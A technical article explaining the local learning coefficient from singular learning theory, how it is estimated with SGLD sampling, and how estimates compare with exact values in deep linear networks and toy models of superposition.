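# Measured values of the local learning coefficient in trained neural networks

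## What the local learning coefficient is and how it is estimated

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how complex a trained neural network's solution is. A neural network turns inputs into outputs using adjustable numbers called parameters, which training changes until the outputs fit a set of examples. Large networks have millions or billions of parameters, but this count is a poor guide to how much a network has learned, because engineers can often remove many of the parameters, or train a much smaller network to imitate the large one, with little loss in performance. The LLC measures how precisely the parameters must be set for the network to keep performing as well as it does. A network with a low LLC works about equally well over a comparatively large range of parameter settings.

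The local learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings produce the same function. Watanabe introduced a learning coefficient for a whole model in 2001. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) defined a local version that applies near the parameters of one trained network, and gave a method for estimating it in networks with up to 100 million parameters. Later measurements in language models have used this method or variants of it.

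The procedure returns an estimate, which may differ from the true LLC. Mathematicians have worked out exact learning coefficients for only a few families of models. These include mixture models, restricted Boltzmann machines, factor analysis and deep linear networks (several weight matrices in a row with no nonlinearity between them), according to *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026). For an image classifier or a language model, only an estimate is available.

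### Volume around a solution

The training loss, L_n(w), is the network's average error on its n training examples with parameters w. In the theory behind the LLC, the error on one example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. This definition covers squared error and cross-entropy, the two most common losses in practice. The population loss, L(w), is the average error over the distribution the examples are drawn from. Researchers cannot compute it for photographs or English text, so they use the training loss instead. A local minimum is a setting w* where every small change of the parameters either raises the population loss or leaves it unchanged. A global minimum is a setting where the population loss is at least as low as at every other setting.

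Now draw a small ball around w* and choose a tolerance ε. Some of the settings in the ball have a population loss within ε of the loss at w*. Call their total volume V(ε). Tightening the tolerance shrinks this volume, and as ε goes to zero the shrinkage follows a power law,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ,

where c is a constant and the exponent λ is the LLC. (The full law can carry an extra factor, a power of log(1/ε), as it does for the loss w1²w2². That factor varies too slowly to alter the exponent.) Halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits of information to pick out the smaller region inside the larger one. Lau and colleagues offer this as the informal meaning of the number: the LLC is how many extra bits it costs to halve an error that is already small.

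Two losses with two parameters each show how different the exponents can be. Take first

L(w1, w2) = w1² + w2².

The minimum is at the origin, and the settings within tolerance ε form a disc of radius √ε. Its area, πε, is proportional to ε to the first power, so λ = 1.

Take next

L(w1, w2) = w1²w2⁴.

This loss is zero along both axes, and the settings within tolerance form a cross around them. Inside the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1, the area of the cross is 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). For small ε the first term dominates, so λ = 1/4. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the cross has an area of 0.76 and the disc has an area of about 0.0003. Reducing the tolerance by a factor of ten thousand reduces the disc's area by the same factor, but reduces the cross's area by a factor of less than ten.

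In the second example, the LLC is different away from the origin. At w1 = 0 and w2 = 0.5, for instance, the loss is still zero, but it rises with the square of w1 and does not depend on w2 while w1 is zero. The nearby low-loss settings fill a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so the LLC there is 1/2. One loss landscape can therefore contain equally good solutions with different LLCs. Watanabe's learning coefficient for the whole model is the smallest LLC among the global minima, which is 1/4 in this case.

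Many older complexity measures use curvature, which is simpler to measure but can miss differences that the LLC detects. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* (Hoogland and van Wingerden, 2023) compares w1²w2⁴ with w1⁴ + w2⁴. At the origin every second derivative of both functions is zero, so no measure built on second derivatives can tell them apart, yet the LLC is 1/4 for the first and 1/2 for the second. The LLC also doesn't change under a smooth, invertible change of parameter coordinates, because such a change stretches volumes by a bounded factor, which alters c but not λ.

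### Why a network can fall far below half its parameter count

In an ordinary statistical model, each setting of the parameters gives a different function, and the loss curves upwards in every direction around a minimum. The loss rises quadratically, so the parameters can move about √ε in each direction before it exceeds the tolerance. With d parameters, the volume is then proportional to (√ε)^d, or ε^(d/2), which gives λ = d/2. Steeper or shallower curvature changes only the constant c, so every minimum of such a model has the same LLC.

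Neural networks break the assumption behind this. The smallest example is a network that multiplies its input x by a weight a and then by a weight b, where the correct output is always x. Every pair with ab = 1 gives the correct output, so the minima form a curve in the plane, and only moving off the curve raises the loss. The volume therefore scales as ε^(1/2) and the LLC is 1/2, whereas an ordinary model with two parameters would have an LLC of 1.

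Each direction in which the loss stays constant lowers the LLC by 1/2 from its maximum of d/2, and each direction in which the loss rises as a fourth power lowers it by 1/4. Large networks have many directions of both kinds, so their LLC can be far below d/2. Solutions with many such directions are usually called "degenerate", and a more degenerate solution has a lower LLC. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) argues that a network at a minimum with a lower LLC should tolerate coarser rounding of its parameters before its loss increases.

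A low LLC does not mean that the network has found a simple rule in the everyday sense. Lau and colleagues constructed a model with a single parameter w between 0 and 1 to make the point:

f(x, w) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x),

where f₁ is something plain, such as the function that returns its input, and f₂ is a random lookup table. If the truth is f₁, the best setting is w = 1. The output departs from f₁ in proportion to the distance from 1, the loss goes up as the square of that distance, and λ = 1/2. If the truth is f₂, the best setting is w = 0, the output departs from f₂ only as w⁸, the loss goes up as w¹⁶, and λ = 1/16. This model finds the random table far easier to hold than the plain function. Lau and colleagues call the example contrived and suspect that real networks behave more sensibly, but they leave that as a conjecture. The LLC is a complexity relative to an architecture and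 a data distribution, so comparisons between networks that share both are the safest.

### From volume to an average loss

Nobody can measure V(ε) directly in a space of a million dimensions. The guide *Learning coefficient estimation* describes the workaround as an instance of the method of moments, in which one sets up a probability distribution with λ as a parameter, draws samples from it, computes an average, and solves for λ.

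The distribution in question favours low loss. It gives each setting w near w* a weight of exp(−nβL(w)), where n is the number of data points and β, the inverse temperature, sets how heavily the loss counts. If the volume with excess loss below ε grows as ε^λ, the amount of parameter space at an excess loss of exactly ε grows as ε^(λ−1). Multiplied by the weight exp(−nβε), this is a gamma distribution, and its mean is λ/(nβ). The average excess loss of the samples, times nβ, is therefore λ. With the training loss in place of the population loss, this gives the estimator:

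λ̂ = nβ [average sampled loss − loss at the trained parameters].

The estimator perturbs the parameters and measures how much the loss rises on average. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* that the more degenerate the landscape around the parameters, the more easily a sampler finds points of low loss there, and the lower the estimate. The average rise in loss is multiplied by nβ, which can be very large. For a million data points and β = 1/log n, nβ is about 72,000, so an average rise of only 0.001 gives an estimate of about 72.

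Setting β = 1/log n compensates for the noise introduced by replacing the population loss with the training loss. Watanabe proved in 2013 that at this inverse temperature, or a fixed multiple of it, the estimator is right on average as n goes to infinity. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) restates the theorem for the local case and acknowledges how far practice departs from it. The theorem assumes samples from a bounded neighbourhood of w*. In practice a soft pull towards w* replaces the boundary, and Lau and colleagues only conjecture that the exponent stays the same. The theorem also assumes that the samples come from the stated distribution. Existing proofs that the usual samplers converge require a limit on how fast the gradient of the loss grows, and deep linear networks violate that requirement. The support for the estimates is mostly experimental, beginning with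 checks on deep linear networks.

### One run of the sampler

The usual sampler is stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is close to ordinary network training with noise added on purpose. A run begins at the trained parameters w*. The program picks a random batch of data, computes the loss on it and records the figure. It then takes a step

Δw = (η/2) [−nβ ∇L_B(w) + γ(w* − w)] + noise,

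where L_B is the loss on the batch, ∇ its gradient and η the step size. The first term in the brackets pushes the parameters downhill. The second pulls them back towards the start with a force that grows with distance, and γ, the localization strength, sets how hard it pulls. The noise is Gaussian with variance η, independent for every parameter. Then comes a new batch, a new recorded loss and a new step, hundreds or many thousands of times over.

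At first the recorded loss climbs, because the noise carries the parameters away from the bottom of the basin. It levels off once the downhill push and the pull back towards w* balance the noise. The program discards the losses recorded during the climb, which is called the burn-in. In their experiments on linear networks and image classifiers, Lau and colleagues discarded the first 90 per cent of each run. The program then averages the remaining losses, subtracts the loss at w* and multiplies by nβ. Many experimenters run several chains from the same starting point and average the results. The example call in the documentation of devinterp, *A library for doing research on developmental interpretability*, uses four chains of 200 draws.

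The experimenter has to choose four things, and the estimate depends on all of them.

In Lau and colleagues' experience, step size matters most. If it is too small, the chain does not spread out enough before it ends, and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors accumulate, and the estimate is too high or overflows. To check the step size, they compute the probability that a related sampler, which corrects its own errors by rejecting bad steps, would have accepted each SGLD step. They recommend a step size that keeps the average probability between 0.9 and 0.95. A low probability indicates numerical error and calls for smaller steps.

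Smaller steps require a longer chain. If the chain stops while the loss is still rising, it underestimates the LLC, and Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow rise can mean a serious underestimate. They say extra steps after the loss has flattened only add computing time, provided the chain stays in the basin where it started.

The localization strength γ keeps the chain there. Too weak a pull lets the sampler wander off to other solutions. Too strong a pull drowns the signal from the loss, and a simple calculation shows how. Suppose that in one direction the loss rises as ½hx² at distance x from w*. That direction adds exactly 1/2 to the true LLC, however small the curvature h. With the pull switched on, a perfect sampler would report

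½ · nβh / (nβh + γ),

which is close to 1/2 for steep directions and close to zero for shallow ones. Lau and colleagues advise values of γ between 1 and 10 when chains misbehave. Urdshals and colleagues used γ = 300 with nβ = 30 for large language models, and at those values a direction with h = 10 counts for a quarter instead of a half.

The inverse temperature β appears both in the sampler and as a multiplier in the estimate, and in principle the two uses cancel. In practice, a larger nβ keeps the sampler at lower loss, where the estimate reflects finer details of the basin, while a smaller nβ lets it reach higher loss, where only the basin's coarse shape matters. The theory supports β = 1/log n and fixed multiples of it. Urdshals and colleagues could not get stable estimates with β = 1/log n on their models, so they fixed nβ at 30.

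### Negative and exploding estimates

A true LLC is always positive, and its estimate should be too. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the average loss near a local minimum of the training loss cannot be lower than the loss at the minimum. A negative estimate therefore means that the sampler found parameters with lower loss than the ones it started from. Either the starting point was not a minimum, or the chain moved from one basin into a deeper one. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) reports an example of the second case, in which the recorded loss dropped abruptly partway through the run as the chain moved to a different solution. Smaller steps helped, but more of them were needed. A shorter chain or a stronger pull toward the starting point can also make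 the estimate positive again, but the shorter chain may explore too little and the stronger pull may hide the shape of the basin.

When an estimate diverges, the step size is usually too large. The program may return no number, or one above d/2, where d is the number of parameters. The LLC cannot exceed d/2, so a higher value comes from a failed run and provides no information about the network.

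Researchers often want the LLC at a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters saved partway through training, when the network has not yet reached a minimum. Strictly speaking, the LLC is not defined there. The formula still gives a number, and Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable values throughout training once the pull toward the checkpoint was strong enough, but the theory does not yet explain what those values estimate.

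### What different experiments can establish

The only way to confirm that an LLC estimate has the right numerical value is to compare it with the exact value. This is possible only for models whose LLC mathematicians have derived, which in practice means deep linear networks and a few very small models.

For other networks, an experimenter can change one training choice, such as the learning rate or the batch size, keep the sampler's settings fixed, and see whether the estimate rises or falls. If it moves in the same direction over repeated runs, the choice affects the estimate. The experiment cannot show whether either estimate is close to the true coefficient.

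Researchers can track the LLC during training by estimating it at successive checkpoints and comparing the curve with changes in what the network can do. This can show that the two change together, and sometimes that the estimate changes while the loss barely does. On its own, the comparison gives no reason to think that one change causes the other.

Researchers test the sampler by repeating the estimate on the same network with different settings or a different algorithm. These tests show how much of a published estimate depends on the network and how much on the method, and whether two networks keep the same ranking when their estimates change.

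## Deep linear networks: estimates checked against exact values

The weight matrices of a deep linear network multiply to give a single matrix. Extra layers therefore don't let the network compute anything new, but they change the loss surface because many different weights give the same product. In the smallest example, the two-weight network, every pair of weights with ab = 1 is a correct solution. In larger networks, multiplying one layer by an invertible matrix and the next by its inverse leaves the product unchanged, so every correct solution belongs to a continuous family of them.

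Linear networks are the main test of LLC estimates because their loss surface is degenerate, they can be made any size and depth, and their exact learning coefficient is known. Miki Aoyagi published a formula for it in 2024 that holds at any depth. Aoyagi has also derived exact values for three-layer networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, but for most other nonlinearities exact values are known only in special cases. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives upper bounds for a broader class.

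### The exact formula

The formula needs only the width of each layer, counting the input and the output as layers, and the rank r of the matrix that the network has to learn. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the matrix's output can vary. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, restates the calculation in full. Call the widths H₀ to H_N and subtract r from each to get the excess widths. Then find a subset of ℓ + 1 layers, with excess widths adding up to S, that meets three conditions:

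- every excess width in the subset is smaller than every excess width outside it
- S is at least ℓ times the largest excess width in the subset
- S is less than ℓ times the smallest excess width outside it

Round S/ℓ up to a whole number M, and let a = S − (M − 1)ℓ. With Q for the sum of the squared excess widths in the subset, the learning coefficient is

λ = [r(H₀ + H_N) − r²]/2 + a(ℓ − a)/(4ℓ) + S²/(4ℓ) − Q/4.

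The first term is half the dimension of the set of matrices with rank r and the right shape, so it is the cost of specifying the map itself. The other terms are the cost of keeping the spare width from adding anything to the output. (Networks with bias terms need an extra 1/2 for each output.)

Take a network with widths 4, 3 and 4 that has to learn a matrix of rank 1. It has 12 + 12 = 24 parameters, so an ordinary model of that size would have a coefficient of 12. The excess widths are 3, 2 and 3. All three layers belong to the subset, because S = 8 is at least 2 × 3. Then ℓ = 2, M = 4 and a = 8 − 3 × 2 = 2. The four terms are 3.5, 0, 64/8 = 8 and 22/4 = 5.5, which gives

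λ = 3.5 + 0 + 8 − 5.5 = 6.

A direct count confirms the answer. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024) proved in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* that the learning coefficient of a linear network is half the codimension of its solution set. The codimension is the number of parameters minus the dimension of the largest piece of the set. Here the solutions are the pairs of matrices with W₂W₁ = B, where B is the matrix to learn. If W₁ has rank 2, it must preserve the one input direction that B uses, and choosing such a matrix takes 8 numbers. The equation then fixes how W₂ acts on the two hidden directions that W₁ reaches but leaves its action on the third free, which adds 4 dimensions. This piece therefore has 12 dimensions, while the pieces where W₁ has rank 1 or rank 3 have 11 each. The codimension is 24 − 12 = 12, so the learning coefficient is 6.

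The same count shows that the solutions do not all have the same LLC. Where W₁ has rank 3 and W₂ has rank 1, the solution set has only 11 dimensions and the LLC is 6.5. Aoyagi's formula gives only the lowest LLC, and a network may be at a solution with a higher one.

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi call linear networks "mildly singular" because their LLC always equals half the codimension of the solution set, which in general is only an upper limit. In the earlier example w₁²w₂⁴, the solution set has codimension 1, so the limit is 1/2, but the LLC at the origin is 1/4. Tests on linear networks therefore don't check an estimator on solutions whose LLC is below the limit.

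### Depth and width

The formula also shows that the coefficient depends only weakly on the number of parameters. The table gives the exact value for several networks that all learn a 4 × 4 matrix of rank 1.

| Layer widths | Parameters (d) | d/2 | Exact λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 4, 3, 4 | 24 | 12 | 6 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 32 | 16 | 7 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 48 | 24 | 6.5 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 64 | 32 | 6.5 |
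| 4, 1000, 4 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 8 |

Widening the single hidden layer raises λ only until the layer has six units. λ then stays at 8, the value for a single matrix with no hidden layer, because the wide layer is no longer in the subset or no longer affects the result. Adding layers of width 4 lowers λ from 8 to 7 and then to 6.5, and adding more doesn't change it further.

Lau and colleagues computed the exact coefficient for many randomly drawn networks with 2 to 800 layers and widths between 100 and 2,000. The coefficient fell as depth increased, even though each extra layer added parameters. They did not use sampling, so the decrease is a property of the loss surface rather than an artifact of the estimator.

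Part of the fall probably comes from how they drew the networks. Drawing more widths at random tends to make the narrowest layer narrower, which lowers λ by itself. The narrowest layer also limits the rank, which they drew between zero and the smallest width. The effect of depth alone is easier to see when every layer has the same width. If the excess width is Δ, the part of λ due to excess width is Δ²/2 for a single layer and falls to Δ(Δ + 1)/4 once there are at least Δ layers. In wide networks, depth can therefore remove about half of this part, but it doesn't change the part due to the map itself.

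### The test up to 100 million parameters

To test the estimator, Lau and colleagues generated random linear networks in six size classes. They chose each network's number of layers and widths at random and drew its weights from a standard normal distribution. They then replaced each weight matrix, with probability 1/2, with one of randomly chosen rank. To generate data, they fed each network inputs drawn uniformly between −10 and 10 and recorded the outputs without adding noise. They then ran SGLD starting from the network's parameters, with batches of 500 examples, γ = 1 and β = 1/log n, and averaged the loss over the last 10 per cent of each chain.

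| Approximate parameters | Layers | Widths | Step size | Steps | Data points | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 1 million | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 1 million | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 1 million | 93 |
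| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 1 million | 54 |

The estimates closely followed the exact learning coefficients across all six classes. Lau and colleagues plot the relative error, (λ − λ̂)/λ, for each class but give no average or worst case, so the closeness of the match can only be judged from the plots. The result is still strong evidence that the method can work at scale. The coefficients ranged over several orders of magnitude, and because λ depends heavily on rank and on the narrowest layers, an estimator based only on the number of parameters would have failed.

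In practice nobody knows the true parameters, so Lau and colleagues repeated the test on networks they had trained. They ran stochastic gradient descent (SGD) for 50,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01 and momentum of 0.9, then started the sampler from the minimum that SGD reached. The estimates still agreed with the exact values. They had worried that using the same data to find the minimum and to estimate the LLC would bias the result, but they saw no sign of bias.

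The noiseless data made this second test easier than it would be on real data. With many more examples than input dimensions and no noise in the outputs, a linear network that fits the training set perfectly has learned the true matrix, so the minimum of the training loss is also a minimum of the population loss. In a classifier trained on photographs, the two minima generally differ, and the test gives little evidence of how much that difference matters.

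The plots also compare the exact learning coefficient of the whole model with an estimate at one randomly chosen minimum. Lau and colleagues acknowledged this and did not expect the LLC to vary much between minima. But in the network with widths 4, 3 and 4, a draw that leaves W₁ at full rank and reduces W₂ to rank 1 gives a minimum with an LLC of 6.5, about 8 per cent above the formula's 6. Even a perfect estimate would be off the line of equality there. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that the formula gives only a lower bound on the true local value in this experiment.

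Some runs failed because their chains diverged. The run counts in the table reflect both these failures and limits on computing power, and Lau and colleagues do not separate the two. They tuned the sampler once for each size class, and insist that each model size needs its own tuning. Larger networks needed smaller steps, and so longer chains. Even within a class, one setting did not suit every network. The average acceptance probability, which they used to check for numerical error, varied between runs and was low in some, where the estimate may be poor.

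Their advice on choosing settings came largely from these same networks, where they could compare an estimate with the exact value. Someone tuning a sampler on a language model can't make that comparison, which is one reason why success here may not carry over to other networks. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, an earlier version of the same study, Furman and Lau (2024) say that accuracy on nonlinear networks will remain an open question until mathematicians can derive exact values for them.

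The theory relies on γ to keep the sampling local, but in directions that don't affect the loss, the short length of these chains did so instead. At a step size of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a pull of γ = 1 takes about four million steps to bring a stray parameter most of the way back, and the chains had only 10,000. Over a chain that short, a parameter with no effect on the loss would typically drift by about 0.07, almost unaffected by the pull. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider the question of what determines the region a chain explores central to explaining why these estimates work at all.

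### Samplers compared at known local values

Hitchcock and Hoogland removed the mismatch between global and local values by building solutions whose own LLC they could calculate. They used two kinds of solution, both in networks with equal widths throughout. At "special" solutions, every layer has the same rank as the true matrix, passes on the same directions, and leaves the spare width unused. These are the most degenerate solutions, and Aoyagi's formula gives their LLC exactly. At "generic" solutions, the layers have different ranks. Their LLC depends on the ranks of all the partial products of the matrices, and calculating it requires solving a series of integer optimization problems. This limited the networks with generic solutions to about 10,000 parameters, while those with special solutions had up to about 100 million.

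Hitchcock and Hoogland compared plain SGLD with four other samplers. Two of these, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, adapt each parameter's step to the recent size of its gradients, so steep directions get smaller steps. The other two, SGHMC and SGNHT, add momentum. Each estimate came from a single chain, and they repeated the measurements over many networks and a range of step sizes.

Every sampler had some step size at which its average error at the special solutions was about zero, but a significant fraction of the plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. The two adaptive samplers were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less between runs. Hitchcock and Hoogland also counted how often the estimates put a pair of networks in the same order as their true LLCs, and the adaptive samplers got more pairs right over more step sizes. For most uses of the LLC, correct ranking matters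 more than absolute error, because researchers usually want to know which of two networks or checkpoints has the higher value.

Plain SGLD's estimates were accurate at generic solutions but consistently too low at special ones. The adaptive samplers' estimates were systematically too high at generic solutions, though with less spread. Lau and colleagues' random networks, whose ranks vary from layer to layer, resemble the generic solutions, which may help explain why plain SGLD did so well in their test.

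Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSPropSGLD to AdamSGLD because its failures are easier to see. This makes them much easier to correct on a network whose true coefficient is unknown. Above a certain step size, RMSPropSGLD's estimates jump to many times the maximum of d/2, and the recorded loss shows large spikes. AdamSGLD gets worse gradually, and the recorded loss shows no sign of the problem.

### Estimates along training

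Furman and Lau also tracked the estimate while a linear network trained. When the initial weights are very small, such a network learns its target in stages. It stays for a while near a saddle, a point where the loss is nearly level but can still fall in some directions. Then the loss drops quickly as the network moves to the next saddle, where its overall matrix has a higher rank.

Furman and Lau used networks with five inputs, five outputs and hidden layers of equal width. The target was a diagonal matrix with entries 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. At regular intervals during training, they estimated the LLC by running SGLD for 100 steps with a step size of 10⁻⁶. Because the network can be at a saddle rather than a minimum, they replaced the training labels with the network's own current outputs, which makes the current parameters a global minimum by construction. The estimate therefore describes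 the map the network has learned so far. Each fall in the training loss came with a rise in the estimate. Furman and Lau note that the loss already shows these transitions in a linear network, so the LLC is not needed to see them.

Aoyagi's formula gives an exact coefficient of 12.5 at every rank from 0 to 5 for networks with five inputs, five outputs and hidden layers of more than ten units. At a lower rank, specifying the map adds less to the coefficient and keeping the spare width from affecting the output adds more, and the two changes cancel exactly. In networks that wide, the rise in the estimate therefore cannot reflect a rise in the exact coefficient.

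The short chains are a likely explanation. At a saddle of rank r, the loss computed from the network's own outputs curves upwards in only r(10 − r) directions, which gives 0, 9, 16, 21, 24 and 25 directions as the rank rises from 0 to 5. The other directions that affect the loss are much flatter near the saddle, and 100 small steps may be too few for them to influence the estimate. If only the curved directions contributed, the estimate would be half their number, rising in steps from 0 to 12.5. Small initial weights also keep the network close to the special solutions, where Hitchcock and Hoogland found that SGLD gives estimates that are too low. The estimate would then track a real change in the network's rank, but through an error in measuring the LLC.

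## Toy models of superposition: estimates at known solutions and along training

The exact LLC is also known for a few solutions of one small nonlinear network, the toy model of superposition. Researchers at Anthropic introduced this model in 2022 to study how a network can store more features than it has dimensions. Each number in the input is one feature, and the network is trained to compress the input into a smaller hidden layer and then reconstruct it. This can work if the features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once, because features that share a dimension then seldom interfere.

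The version in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* has six features and two hidden dimensions. Each feature i has a vector W_i in the plane and a bias b_i, which makes 18 parameters. The output is

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

When only feature j is active, with strength x, output i is ReLU((W_i·W_j)x + b_i). The output should be x for the active feature and zero for the other five. Features whose vectors are at least a right angle apart don't interfere, because the ReLU turns negative values into zero. Features at a smaller angle interfere, but a negative bias can reduce the unwanted output.

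Chen and colleagues studied the limit of high sparsity, where every input has exactly one active feature, chosen at random, with a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The expected squared error then splits into 36 integrals, one for each pair of active feature and output. Each integrand is the squared error of a straight line cut off at zero, so the only complication is where the line crosses zero. The integrals add up to the exact population loss, which can rarely be calculated for a nonlinear network.

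### Polygons and their losses

Chen and colleagues used this formula to look for critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero. They tried arrangements of k vectors with equal lengths, angles and biases. Setting the derivatives to zero leaves two polynomial equations, for the length and the bias, which they solved numerically. The solutions are regular polygons, or k-gons.

In the 4-gon, the vectors have length 1 and the biases are zero. The network reconstructs four features perfectly and ignores the other two. In the 5-gon, neighbouring vectors are only 72 degrees apart, so an active feature also produces some output for its neighbours. A length of 1.17 and a bias of −0.28 limit this interference, so a feature at full strength produces 1.09 at its own output and 0.14 at each neighbour's. The 6-gon represents every feature but has more interference, with a length of 1.32 and a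 bias of −0.62.

Each polygon has variants. A feature left out of the polygon has a vector of length zero. If its bias is negative, its output is always zero. If its bias is 1/12, the network always outputs the feature's average value, which is a slightly better estimate than zero. A plus sign in the polygon's name marks each feature with this positive bias. In a 4-gon, a corner can also be "dead", with a bias so negative that its output is always zero, and a minus sign marks each dead corner. The 4++−-gon therefore represents three features, outputs the average value for two and outputs zero for one.

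The loss of a 4-gon is 1/18 (0.0556) for each feature that the network ignores plus 0.0486 for each feature with the positive bias. The table gives the loss, the LLC estimate, its standard deviation across sampling chains and the sampler's step size for all 18 known types.

| k-gon | Features represented | Loss | Exact LLC | LLC estimate (s.d.) | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4−−−− | 0 | 0.3333 | 0 | 0.00 (0.00) | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
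| 4+−−−− | 0 | 0.3264 | unknown | 0.54 (0.16) | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 4++−−−− | 0 | 0.3194 | unknown | 1.00 (0.54) | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 4−−− | 1 | 0.2778 | unknown | 1.02 (0.74) | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 4+−−− | 1 | 0.2708 | unknown | 1.62 (0.89) | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 4++−−− | 1 | 0.2639 | unknown | 1.90 (0.76) | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 4−− | 2 | 0.2222 | unknown | 1.69 (0.88) | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 4+−− | 2 | 0.2153 | unknown | 2.10 (1.00) | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
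| 4++−− | 2 | 0.2083 | unknown | 2.60 (0.88) | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 4− | 3 | 0.1667 | unknown | 2.99 (0.35) | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 4+− | 3 | 0.1597 | unknown | 3.39 (0.65) | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 4++− | 3 | 0.1528 | unknown | 4.10 (0.65) | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 4 | 4 | 0.1111 | unknown | 5.30 (0.04) | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4+ | 4 | 0.1042 | unknown | 5.76 (1.53) | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4++ | 4 | 0.0972 | unknown | 6.20 (0.99) | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5 | 5 | 0.0687 | 7 | 7.71 (0.85) | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
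| 5+ | 5 | 0.0618 | 8.5 | 9.91 (1.27) | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 6 | 6 | 0.0482 | 8.5 | 9.03 (0.59) | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

Each exact LLC here is half the number of independent parameter directions that affect the loss. Rotating all the vectors together never changes the loss, so at most 17 of the 18 directions count. All 17 count at the 6-gon, which gives an LLC of 17/2 = 8.5. At the 5-gon, small changes to the sixth feature's two weights and its bias have no effect, so 14 directions remain and the LLC is 7. At the 5+-gon, the sixth bias is positive, and moving it away from 1/12 or the sixth vector away from zero changes the loss. All 17 directions therefore count again, and the LLC is 8.5. At the 4−−−−-gon, every output is zero and stays zero under small changes, so the LLC is 0.

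The other 4-gons have no such count, because the curvature of the loss there depends on the direction of approach. For a network with only four features, Chen and colleagues found that the LLC of the 4-gon is 4, 4.5, 5 or 5.5, depending on this direction.

The estimates for the three lowest-loss polygons are all too high, by between 0.5 and 1.4. Two of them exceed the upper limit of d/2, which is 9 here. The estimate for the 5+-gon is also higher than the one for the 6-gon, although their exact values are equal. The spread between chains is large enough to account for the difference. The estimates still separate the 5-gon from the two more complex solutions.

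### Which sampling chains counted

For the table, Chen and colleagues used 5,000 data points, a localization strength of 0.1 and ten chains of 10,000 steps for each polygon. To exclude chains that had moved to a better polygon, they discarded every chain in which more than 5 per cent of the samples had a lower loss than the starting polygon. They chose the step size by hand for each group of three polygons with similar losses, so that most chains met this criterion.

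Discarding the chains that reached lower loss raises the average estimate of those that remain. The hand-picked step sizes probably lower the estimates for the high-loss polygons, because chains that explore less tend to give lower estimates. The step size grows a hundredfold from the top of the table to the bottom, while the number of steps stays the same. Over 10,000 steps, a parameter with no effect on the loss would typically drift by 0.07 at the smallest step size and by 0.7 at the largest. Part of the rise in the estimates down the table may therefore come from the choice of step size.

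The settings can't explain all of the variation in the estimates, because within each group of three 4-gons, which share a step size, each added positive bias raises the estimate by 0.3 to 0.7. Chen and colleagues also report the same general ordering from their training experiments, which used one step size for every polygon.

The estimate is harder to interpret at a plateau that is not a minimum, because the LLC is not strictly defined there. At a saddle, parameter settings with lower loss lie arbitrarily close to w*, so the volume of settings whose loss is no more than ε above the loss at w* doesn't shrink to zero with ε. The estimate then depends on how soon the sampling chain moves to lower loss. Discarding chains that make this move gives a more stable average, but there is no exact value to compare it with.

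The 5-gon, 5+-gon and 6-gon are local minima, but a sampling chain can still escape from them. The 5-gon's minimum, for example, is a wide, flat region, and a chain that drifts to its edge can reach lower loss.

### Loss against complexity as the data grow

Chen and colleagues used the exact LLCs to predict which polygon a Bayesian learner would favour. Bayesian learning produces a probability distribution over parameter settings, called the posterior, instead of a single setting. With n data points, each setting gets a weight of about exp(−nL) times its prior weight, the weight it had before any data.

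The total weight near a solution depends on its loss and on how much volume surrounds it. Only settings with an excess loss of up to about 1/n contribute much, and their volume is proportional to n^(−λ). The total is therefore roughly exp(−nL) × n^(−λ). Its negative logarithm is the free energy,

F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where the logarithm is natural and the formula leaves out terms that grow more slowly. The solution with the lowest free energy has the most weight. Because n grows faster than log n, a simple solution with a high loss can win when data are scarce, but a more complex one with a lower loss wins in the end.

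For the 5-gon and the 6-gon, the formula gives:

| Data points | 5-gon: 0.06874n + 7 log n | 6-gon: 0.04819n + 8.5 log n |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39.1 | 44.0 |
| 445 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
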